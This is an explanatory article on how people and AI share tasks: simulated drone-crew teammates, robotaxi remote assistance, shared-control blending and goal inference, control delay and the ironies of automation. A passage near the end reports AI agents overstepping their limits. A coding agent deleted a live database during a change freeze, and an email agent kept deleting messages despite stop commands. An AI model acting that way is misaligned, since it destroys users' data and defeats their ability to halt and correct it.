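# Simulated teammates and tele-operated devices: how people and AI share a task, how the sharing fails, and who answers for it

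## What simulated teammates and tele-operated devices are

People and AI systems share tasks in two main arrangements. In one, an AI system fills a role in a team that a person would otherwise fill, such as the pilot's role in a drone crew. In the other, an AI system and a distant person both help run a single machine, such as a driverless taxi, a surgical robot or a household humanoid. Both arrangements split perception, decision and action between a human and a computer, which makes it hard to predict how the pair will perform and to settle who should answer for an accident.

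An example of the first arrangement is a drone simulator in the United States, whose task researchers modelled on the ground station of the Air Force's Predator drone. Three crew members each face two monitors and type messages to one another. The navigator sends the route, the photographer states what altitude and airspeed a picture needs, and the pilot flies the simulated aircraft from waypoint to waypoint through a 40-minute mission. *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* (Myers, 2016) describes a version in which the pilot is a computer program that reads its teammates' messages, moves a mouse pointer to set course and speed, and types replies.

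The second arrangement is used when a robotaxi reaches a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an odd pattern. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the car's driving software can then ask a remote employee which lane the cones close. The employee sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the feeds. The software combines the answer with its own sensor data and keeps control of the car throughout. It sometimes stops the car even after receiving an answer, if it rates stopping as safest.

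The program in the simulator is a *simulated teammate*, an AI system with a role on the team (many studies say "synthetic teammate"). A crew that includes one is a *human-autonomy team*, which has at least one person and one autonomous agent who depend on each other to finish a shared task. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese adds that the agent must have a unique role and a significant degree of agency, which seems to rule out an autopilot that only holds altitude. Such teams rely on conventions. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners use the same one. For example, a crew could send the altitude before or after the waypoint, as long as everyone expects the same order.

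The robotaxi is a *tele-operated device*, a machine that acts in one place while a person elsewhere, the *remote operator*, controls, guides or supervises it. A simulated teammate has its own controls and affects its human partners largely through messages. In a tele-operated device, the person and the AI act through the same wheels or robot arm, so the device can make only one movement even when they disagree. The two arrangements can also be combined. A drone is a tele-operated device, and the simulated pilot takes the remote operator's place in its crew.

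### From direct control to remote assistance

Engineers can divide the work of running a distant machine in several ways. The most manual is direct remote control, in which a person watches through cameras and moves a joystick or a replica of the robot's arm, and the machine copies the movement. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, defines teleoperation as the extension of a person's sensing and manipulating capability to a remote location.

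In *shared control*, a person and an AI contribute to a machine's movement at the same time. The designer must choose an *arbitration* rule, which sets how much weight each one's commands get. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, describe an early system in which the person gave simplified commands to a robot hand and the software moved the individual fingers. In *traded control*, the person and the machine take turns. A *handover* occurs when control passes between them, either way.

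In *supervisory control*, the person controls the motion less directly. They set goals and intervene now and then, while the machine senses the result of each movement and corrects the next one itself. For example, the operator of a robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s could store a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt: grasp the nut, turn it half a revolution, pull. If the arm's sensors measured more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, took a fresh grip and repeated the turn. Otherwise, the nut was free, and the program returned control to the operator with the nut still in the gripper. The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling on the control stick.

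With *remote assistance*, a distant person gives an automated vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle goes on driving itself.

| Arrangement | Who perceives | Who decides | Who moves the machine | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | The person, through cameras and other sensors | The person | The person, whose commands the machine copies | The person |
| Shared control | Both | Both, moment by moment | Both, through the arbitration rule | Depends on the arbitration rule |
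| Supervisory control | The machine in detail, the person through displays | The person sets goals, the machine settles details | The machine | The person, by taking over |
| Remote assistance | The machine, plus the person on request | The machine, with the person's advice | The machine | The machine, which can reject the advice |

In the last two rows, a supervisor can take the controls from the software, whereas the software can ignore a remote assistant's answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) presents this as a safeguard, saying that the company's assistants do not continuously monitor the cars and that the driving system can use or reject what they send. But software can reject only advice it can recognise as bad. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator,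 describes a robotaxi that drove past a loading school bus after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a question about the bus's signals.

The literature uses these terms more loosely than the table does. According to Hagenow and colleagues, engineers at first treated shared control as a subset of supervisory control, and "supervisory control" became an umbrella term for many kinds of teleoperation. The newer term "shared autonomy" overlaps so much with "shared control" that Hagenow and colleagues use the two interchangeably.

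### Remote driving, remote assistance and the safe stop

The usual reference for road vehicles is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Waymo places its robotaxis at Level 4, where the automated system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular area or time of day, and handles its own failures.

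*Remote driving*, under this standard, means that a distant person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. The remote driver watches for hazards and has the authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed. In *remote assistance*, a person helps when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, but the system still does all of the driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The standard avoids the word "teleoperation" because other authors use it inconsistently.

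The two categories differ in who drives in real time, not in how much the person's answer matters. In another of the standard's examples, a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the remote person supplies a whole new path around them. This still counts as assistance because the software follows the path by itself.

Companies use this distinction when describing their services. Waymo says its service does not rely on remote drivers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the office of US Senator Ed Markey that its specialists can only provide information and advice and that its design does not allow remote operation. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, also describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle.

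In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026), a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, rejects the framing. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. The British standards body's definitions are somewhat closer to his concern. BSI (2023) counts a safety-critical intervention from beyond line of sight as remote driving and excludes immediate interventions of that kind from remote assistance. If the companies describe their systems accurately, the labels they use are correct under SAE's wording. Koopman's point still holds, because a definition based on who steers cannot be used to judge whether an assistant's mistaken answer will lead to a crash.

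The distinction does matter for *latency*, the delay before an operator sees what has happened at the device, or before a command takes effect. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its US operations centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and a steering command would still have to travel back. This delay affects every correction a remote driver makes, whereas it only postpones a remote assistant's answer to a question about a stationary car.

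When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue, it is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system must be able to do this without help, for instance by leaving the active lanes of a motorway before it stops, or by switching to backup power after an electrical failure. At Level 3, a human has to be ready to take over. If a radar sensor fails, the system requests a handover and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while the person takes control.

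The name suggests more safety than the definition requires. A vehicle can meet the definition by stopping in its current path of travel, where it may block other traffic. Someone may then have to move it. Waymo, for example, sends a roadside team to retrieve some vehicles manually.

### How the two arrangements developed

Modern remote manipulation began around 1945, according to Sheridan, when Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed paired mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. An operator outside a shielded "hot cell" moved one arm, and a linkage made its twin inside the cell copy the motion. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkage, and closed-circuit television let the operator work from any distance. The US Navy fitted such arms to submarines, and offshore oil firms used them in place of divers.

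As operators worked from farther away, signals took longer to travel between them and their machines. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown the problems this delay causes, and operators encountered them on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. When force feedback from a remote arm reaches the operator's hand late, it makes the movement unstable, so operators resort to moving the arm a little, then waiting to see the result. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control as a solution. The person sends a goal and the machine makes the fast corrections on the spot, so the delay doesn't affect those corrections. The method also helps when there is no delay, because a gripper that is about to drop something must react faster than a distant human can. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined the same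 division of labour for underwater vehicles and their arms.

Shared control appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in systems that monitored the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the motion to fit. Space engineers needed this compromise because full autonomy was unreliable and direct control was too slow. By the early 1990s, ROTEX, a German space robot experiment, was using local sensor feedback for tasks such as turning a shaft.

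Simulated teammates, by contrast, were developed to reduce the cost of training. A team can train only when all its members are present, so an organisation that is short of one must pay an expert to play the part. Myers, a cognitive scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and his co-authors built the AI drone pilot to stand in for the missing member. They wrote it in ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thought and action down to fractions of a second, and deliberately gave it human weaknesses. It can forget, and it takes time to move its attention and its mouse pointer. They reasoned that trainees who practise with a flawless, instant partner would expect perfection from colleagues in the field.

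The simulated pilot has separate components for understanding language, representing the situation, operating the controls, managing dialogue and composing messages. Most of them share a central rule processor that only one can use at a time, so the program cannot work the flight controls while it reads a message. The program also follows a human pattern when it chooses a waypoint from an alphabetical list of 109 names. To decide whether to scroll forward or back, it compares names letter by letter, using chunks of the alphabet based on how children learn it from a song.

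Newer controllers for tele-operated devices rely more on learning from data than on hand-written rules. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024. Mathematical optimisation was still the most common approach, with 41 papers, and 32 blended the two inputs. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, appeared in 20 papers, and its use grew sharply in the last year. Only three papers used large language models, mostly to set high-level tasks or infer what the user wants. The survey treats generative methods separately because they were changing too fast for a structured count.

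### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what follows from a given division of work, such as how a delay affects a steering loop, but not how often real people and machines get into that situation. Controlled experiments come closer, because researchers can replace a human pilot with a program and compare the crews. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020) found 76 articles that met their criteria. They judged some findings clear and consistent, but called for research on the mechanisms that link a team's inputs to its outputs. Experiments on shared control tend to be small. In the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among studies with more than two was 10. Ten people may be enough to detect a large effect on a laboratory task, but they will rarely produce the unusual failures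 that matter on a road or in an operating theatre.

Records from deployed devices cover far more hours, under real conditions, but the companies that operate the devices often compile them. Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. This figure does not show how often the agents answer wrongly. Accident investigators can examine one event in more detail, but a single case cannot establish a failure rate. The NTSB was able to give the wording of the robotaxi's question and the city where the agent worked, although its March 2026 report did not yet state a probable cause.

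Studies of blame measure how people assign responsibility, which may differ from how they ought to. Much of that work is guided by two ideas. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. A *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Elish's term, is a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The law assigns duties even when philosophers disagree about who deserves blame, but its categories may not match those of engineers. SAE International cautions that "driver" and "operator" may have different legal and technical meanings.

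## Theory: how a person and an AI can steer one machine

When a person and an AI share control of a robot arm or a vehicle, most designs produce a single command in three steps. The AI infers the operator's goal, plans its own movement towards it, and combines its command with the operator's.

### Inferring the goal

The software receives a stream of joystick or hand movements and no statement of their purpose. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, treat this as a problem of probability. The software starts from a list of candidate goals, such as a mug and a bottle on a table, and applies Bayes' rule to each one:

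P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the operator moves. P(movements | goal) is the probability that someone heading for that goal would move as the operator has. To calculate it, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people try to keep some quantity low, such as the length of their path, and that the probability of a path falls exponentially as that quantity rises. A goal therefore becomes less likely as the operator's movements become a longer detour on the way to it.

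Suppose the operator's hand has moved 50 centimetres in a straight line. The bottle was 80 centimetres from the starting point and is now 50 centimetres from the hand. The mug was 100 centimetres away and is now 55. If the operator wants the bottle, the whole trip will be 100 centimetres, a detour of 20. If they want the mug, it will be 105 centimetres, a detour of only 5. If the likelihood falls by a factor of e for every 10 centimetres of detour, it is e^−2 ≈ 0.135 for the bottle and e^−0.5 ≈ 0.607 for the mug. If both objects were equally likely at the start, the mug now has a probability of 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135), or about 82%.

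A program that picked the nearest object would choose the bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa compared this rule with a method that took the starting point into account, using the recorded movements of eight students who had steered a robot arm towards the farther of two objects. The second method identified the right object for much more of each movement. The set-up put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but they estimated that it would have done worse even without it.

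### Blending two commands

Once the software has picked a goal, it computes how it would move there itself. It then mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_AI

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and α is the AI's share, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the operator has direct remote control, and at α = 1 the AI moves the machine alone. In traded control, α jumps between those two values.

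Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how confident the AI is in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 50 centimetres and the hand is 20 centimetres from the mug, c is 0.6. If the designer sets α equal to c, and the operator commands a forward speed of 10 centimetres a second while the AI commands 5, the arm moves at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 centimetres a second.

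The designer still has to decide how far to trust that confidence. In the same study, the eight students used a "timid" setting, in which α levelled off below 1, and an "aggressive" one, in which the AI took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Aggressive help was faster when the object was hard to reach and the AI had the right goal, but timid help was faster when the AI had the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive setting would save time overall only if the AI was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure is imprecise because the sample was so small, but it shows that a few wrong guesses can cancel the time saved by many right ones. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), their longer paper, concludes that α should also depend on the AI's confidence in the user.

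Other designs are simpler or more cautious. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) always gives the operator and an obstacle-avoidance program equal weight, a split its authors chose by rule of thumb. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) raises α with confidence but caps it at 0.8, because earlier studies found that users want to keep some control.

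Confidence can also mislead when it only compares the goals on the list. If the operator is reaching for a spoon that isn't on the list, the mug may still look far more likely than the bottle, and the AI will pull the arm towards the mug. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses this by measuring how well the best goal explains the operator's movements, not just whether it explains them better than the other goals do. If the best goal explains them badly, the AI's share falls.

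Two opposed commands can also cancel out. If α is 0.5 and the operator pushes right while the AI pushes left equally hard, the arm stops. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the operator can escape such a stall by pushing in another direction, unless the AI exactly cancels every possible push. Their proof does not rule out collisions.

### How two safe commands produce a crash

Imagine a small robot driving at 1 metre a second towards an obstacle 1 metre wide and 2 metres ahead. The operator steers left at half a metre a second. The AI has found a path on the right and steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would move the robot 1 metre sideways by the time it reached the obstacle, enough to clear it.

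If right is positive, the blended sideways speed is (1 − α)(−0.5) + α(0.5) = α − 0.5 metres a second. After two seconds the robot has moved 2α − 1 metres sideways. At α = 0.5 it has not moved sideways and drives into the middle of the obstacle. It must be at least half a metre off centre to get past, so every α between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to a collision. At α = 0.8 the robot passes on the right, against the operator's choice. At α = 0.2 it passes on the left, but moves sideways more slowly than it would without the AI's input.

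*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) shows that this flaw is general. If the operator's preferences and the AI's each form a bell curve around one path, a weighted average is the best compromise. If either has several peaks, such as one for a path on each side of an obstacle, the average can fall between them. No formula for the weight α fixes this, because the AI discards all but one of its paths before blending starts.

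Trautman proposes keeping every safe path and weighting each by how closely it agrees with the operator. Suppose the AI scores the right-hand path at 0.6 and the left-hand path at 0.4, and the operator is following the left-hand path, 2 metres from the right-hand one. If agreement falls off as a bell curve with a spread of 1 metre, the right-hand path's score is multiplied by e^−2 ≈ 0.135 and drops to 0.08, while the left-hand path's score stays at 0.4. The robot then goes left, with the AI's help. Trautman ran no experiments, and the method needs a good model of what the operator might do. A real robot also recalculates its command many times a second, so an operator who sees it heading for the obstacle can steer harder, although this helps less on a slow connection.

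In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice kept blending human and robot control, but trained the arbitration rule to recognise when the robot has two ways round an obstacle or two candidate goals. The rule then gives the human more authority, so the operator's choice prevails, though the robot assists less at that point.

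### Helping before the goal is clear

Many early systems gave no help until they had settled on one goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani and colleagues instead described the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when an important fact is hidden. The hidden fact is the operator's goal, and each joystick movement gives evidence about it.

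An exact solution takes too much computation, so they used a shortcut. For each possible movement a and each goal g, the software estimates Q(a, g), the cost of finishing the task after making that movement. It then chooses the movement with the lowest average cost, weighting each goal by its probability:

choose a to minimise Σ P(g)·Q(a, g)

In the obstacle example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the operator wants to reach something on the left and a 20% chance that the target is on the right. Steering towards the correct side carries a penalty of 2, and steering towards the wrong side a penalty of 5, because the robot has to come back. Driving straight on carries a penalty of 100 whichever goal is right. The average penalty is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 for left, 4.4 for right and 100 for straight on. Because the software averages penalties instead of commands, it does not choose the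 path into the obstacle. If the mug and the bottle are both at the far end of the table, the arm can also start moving that way before the software has determined which one the operator wants.

The method still needs a list of goals and a sensible way to score actions for each one. The shortcut also assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next movement, so the software never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues note that it works well when information is easy to gather. It therefore suits an operator who constantly moves a joystick better than one who nudges it occasionally.

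### Learned assistance

In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine developed a method that needed neither a list of goals nor a model of how the machine moves. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to estimate how good each action was, given the machine's situation and the operator's input. The software carried out the action closest to the operator's among those that scored well enough, instead of averaging two actions. The method did need a reward signal and a lot of training, and the designer still had to decide how well an action had to score, which is much like choosing α.

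Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples of their training data, offered another way to share control. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) described adding some noise to the operator's command and then having a diffusion model, trained on demonstrations of the task, remove it. The resulting command resembles both the operator's and those in the demonstrations, and adding more noise moves it closer to the demonstrations. The method needs no reward signal, but it may pull the machine back toward typical behavior when the operator wants something unusual.

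The systems of 2025 and 2026 start from much larger networks. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces motor commands, so designers do not have to program each task separately. But these models often fail when they work alone. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of 47% and 35% for two leading models on a public benchmark. It notes that the models often interpret the task correctly and bring the gripper close to the right object, but then mishandle the contact.

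In their system, the user says what they want, and the model moves the arm towards the object. A small network monitors images from the camera on the robot's wrist. When it detects that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper, the system pauses the gripper and uses an on-screen message and a vibration to prompt the user to take over with a joystick. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

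While the user steers, the software treats the joystick command as evidence about the right movement and uses Bayes' rule again:

P(movement | command) ∝ P(command | movement) × P(movement)

The model supplies P(movement), an estimate of which movements are plausible. The designer sets how exact the joystick command is assumed to be, and this setting plays the role of α. Because the command shapes the movement while the model is generating it, the result should stay closer to movements the model rates as plausible than a simple average would. To run fast enough, however, the software approximates the possible movements with a single bell curve around its current estimate. Trautman warned about this kind of simplification, so the method may still have the obstacle problem. Song and colleagues report more success than with the model alone and less effort for users than with a joystick alone.

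Other recent systems focus on inferring the operator's intent. *Casper* (2025) uses a model trained on images and text to match the operator's recent movements to a skill and an object from a fixed library, and the operator confirms before the robot acts. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, point out that the current step may not reveal its purpose, since someone who picks up an apple may want to put it on a plate or hand it to a person. They assembled 6,600 recordings of robots at work and used 5,500 to train a model that writes out both the current action and its purpose, as in "put the apple on the plate". If the operator approves the sentence, a vision-language-action model takes it as an instruction and finishes the task.

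The model's guesses at the purpose scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Luna. The model still scored 0.72 when its training recordings contained neither the action nor the purpose. In five tasks on a real robot arm, operators spent about 40% less time steering with the model than when GPT-5.6 Luna inferred their intent, though each task had only five trials. The system hands over control instead of blending the two commands, so they never cancel out. The operator can reject a wrong guess before the robot acts on it, but has to check a sentence during the job.

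*BlenDAgger* (2026) still uses blending when a person corrects a robot that is learning a task. The person's share of control grows when the robot's policy is uncertain, when the two commands disagree or when the person pushes hard. The software changes the share gradually so that the person can adjust. In the obstacle example, this method would give the operator most of the control, provided the change came soon enough.

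### Why delay makes a machine hard to steer

All of these methods assume that the operator can see what the machine is doing now, but a remote operator sees it after a short delay and keeps correcting an error that may already be gone.

In this example, a vehicle has been running 1 metre to the right of its lane's centre. Once a second, the operator looks at the screen and shifts the vehicle sideways to cancel the offset they see. The table gives the vehicle's position in metres from the centre, with negative numbers to the left.

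| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture 1 second old | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Picture 1 second old, corrections halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Picture 2 seconds old | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With a picture one second old, the vehicle reaches the centre after the first correction, but the screen still shows it on the right. The operator therefore shifts it left again, past the centre. The same thing then happens in the other direction, and the swings never die out. With a two-second delay, they grow. Halving the corrections brings the vehicle back under control, but it returns to the centre more slowly.

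The same trade-off holds for an operator who steers continuously. If x is the distance from the centre, k is the strength of the correction and τ is the total delay, the position follows

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

The vehicle returns without overshooting if kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37. Above that it swings from side to side, and once kτ passes π/2, about 1.57, the swings grow. With a delay of half a second, k must stay below about 0.74 per second to avoid overshoot, and doubling the delay halves that limit. Real drivers can anticipate, so they do better than this equation predicts. Still, the review *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026) cites experiments in which drivers' steering oscillated more at round-trip delays of around 300 milliseconds.

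An operator can avoid the problem by moving the machine a little and then waiting, because the picture is correct again one delay after the machine stops. Each movement then requires a wait of at least one round trip. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a job with 20 small movements there would include 52 seconds of waiting. The method only works for machines that can safely stop between movements, which rules out a car in moving traffic.

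Force feedback makes the delay a bigger problem. When a remote arm touches a wall, its controls push back on the operator's hand. If the push arrives late, the hand may already be moving away, and the push adds to that movement instead of resisting it. The arm and the hand can then drive each other back and forth. Since the late 1980s, engineers have prevented this by limiting the energy that the link can feed back, usually with extra damping. According to the review, this makes the system stable but dulls the operator's sense of what the arm is touching.

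Under supervisory control, the machine makes quick corrections itself, so the communication delay doesn't slow them. In one system described in the review, a gripper uses touch and slip sensors to adjust its hold on delicate fibres while a distant operator guides the arm by video. Delayed video doesn't affect the grip, because the signals that control it never leave the robot.

The operator's goals and interventions still arrive late. Suppose a remote driver is in charge of a vehicle moving at 10 miles an hour (4.47 metres a second), and a child steps into the road. The picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the driver, the driver takes one second to react, and the brake command takes another 250 milliseconds to arrive. In those 1.5 seconds the vehicle travels about 6.7 metres before it begins to slow down. At 30 miles an hour the distance is about 20 metres. If a program on board recognised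 the child and reacted within a tenth of a second, the slower vehicle would travel less than half a metre before braking.

Delay also affects goal inference, because the operator is responding to an old picture. Software that compares the operator's movement with the machine's present position can mistake a late correction for a change of goal. The AI's computing time adds to the lag. Song and colleagues cut this time from about 150 to 60 milliseconds for their model and had it compute each new stretch of movement while the arm was carrying out the previous one.

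### What the models assume about the operator

The basic version of goal inference assumes that the operator has one fixed goal from the list and moves sensibly towards it. The first assumption fails when the operator changes their mind. Suppose the evidence in the earlier example favours the mug by 99 to 1, and the operator then decides to take the bottle. Before the odds return to even, the hand's distance to the bottle must shrink by 46 centimetres more than its distance to the mug. Until then the AI keeps helping with the wrong object, and it helps strongly if α depends on those odds.

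People also have reasons for taking a path that looks inefficient. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move the arm one joint at a time, to break a difficult movement into easier ones, and others take different routes around obstacles. A model that assumes people take short paths treats these habits as evidence about the goal. It is also less reliable when one object is directly behind another. A straight reach for the nearer object fits the farther one equally well, and any small wobble counts more against the nearer one, so the software selects the farther one. Training on recordings of real operators may help with common habits, but it helps less with people who move in ways the recordings don't include.

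The models also usually assume that the AI's help doesn't affect how the operator moves. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, users moved less precisely when the assistance was aggressive, which made their goals harder to predict. When the robot headed for the wrong object, they quickly pushed against it, which gave the software a clear sign of the mistake. But some users followed the robot's movements without realising they were no longer in control. Their inputs then matched the AI's prediction because the AI was leading them, and the software could not distinguish this from a correct guess.

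## Theory: why joint human-machine action fails

The users who followed a robot arm without realising it was leading them had working controls and software, but their coordination with the arm had broken down. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) examines how people coordinate and what a machine would need to take part.

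They start from an agreement, usually unspoken, that they call the Basic Compact. Each party agrees to work towards the shared goals, put aside some of its own short-term aims and clear up any misunderstandings it notices. Anyone who can no longer do their part has to tell the others. The parties must also be able to predict one another, redirect one another and maintain *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

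### How an AI can break the agreement

People plan their own actions around what they expect others to do. Members of skilled teams learn to predict one another through long experience, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. An AI that keeps learning can be harder to predict. If a shared-control system adjusts to the operator's habits, an operator who has just got used to the robot arm may have to get used to it again. Klein and colleagues warn that operators may then stop trying to adapt. Even an AI that behaves consistently can surprise its partners if it has learned a convention they don't use.

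Partners need to redirect one another when conditions change. Klein and colleagues favoured explicit policies, which are limits on a machine's behaviour that people can alter while it is running. Many recent AI agents receive their limits as text, in the same form as their instructions, and don't always keep to them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, describes a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. In another case, an agent began deleting a woman's emails and continued despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

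Common ground wears away unless someone maintains it. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. Similarly, when a robotaxi requests help from a remote employee, its software may be unable to detect whether the employee noticed the detail that matters. The employee also joins in the middle of the event. Waymo's rewindable video can show some of what happened earlier, if there is time to watch it.

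Automation often hides problems it should report. When ice makes one wing produce less lift than the other, an autopilot can correct for the difference without alerting the crew. The correction grows until the autopilot nears its limit. The crew may then take over too late, or be unprepared for how the aircraft handles.

An alarm at a fixed threshold only partly solves this. In a made-up example, an autopilot can apply 10 units of correction, ice adds one unit a minute, and ordinary gusts sometimes require 4. An alarm set at 3 will go off in harmless gusts, and the crew will learn to ignore it. An alarm set at 9 leaves the crew one minute before the autopilot reaches its limit. A better signal would distinguish a steady rise from a brief jump.

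Signals also take time and attention, so Klein and colleagues say every party must help limit the effort of coordinating. A simulated drone pilot that announced every small course change would make the messages its crew needed hard to notice. Klein and colleagues concluded in 2004 that no automation, existing or in prospect, could fully enter into the kind of agreement that people make. They thought a machine might at best one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and anticipating poorly. Language models have since become far better at conversation, but that doesn't guarantee that they will keep to an agreement or anticipate what their teammates need. The Replit agent, for example, deleted the database without permission and then clearly stated that it had.

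### The ironies of automation

A designer may assign a person to watch a machine that can't be relied on to report its own problems. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this leaves people to handle the hardest moments and takes away the practice they need to do it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. This leaves the operator with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, plus monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

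Taking over from an automated plant's controls requires skill. Experienced operators change the plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching screens may perform like a beginner. The plant is also likely to be behaving abnormally when the operator takes over, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have this experience.

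The person taking over also needs to know what has been happening. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an emergency at once doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than people, operators can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

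Some of these problems have remedies. Where stopping is easy and causes little disruption, the system can shut itself down, as a robotaxi does when it pulls over, but an aircraft in the air cannot. Operators can run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

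The argument includes no estimate of how much skill people lose or how fast, and it applies unevenly to tele-operated devices. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. Remote assistants who answer questions all day therefore get practice at it, but a remote driver who takes over only in emergencies gets very little practice at driving. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, point to US Department of Defense investments in autonomy that raised operating costs. They argue that technology can require more people, training and expertise when designers neglect "teaming intelligence", the knowledge and skill needed to manage how team members depend on one another.

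### Three ways to lose track of a machine

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on the risks of working with AI, describes how people lose it when they become passive supervisors, a condition known as being "out of the loop". The crew in the icing example had lost situation awareness. The aircraft was flying normally, but they didn't know how close the autopilot was to its limit.

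*Mode confusion* occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another. They may then misread its behaviour or give a command that has an unintended effect. Klein and colleagues cite research in which flight management systems, the computers that guide an airliner along a programmed route, sometimes left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A pilot can know the aircraft's exact position and height and still be wrong about whether the autopilot will level off.

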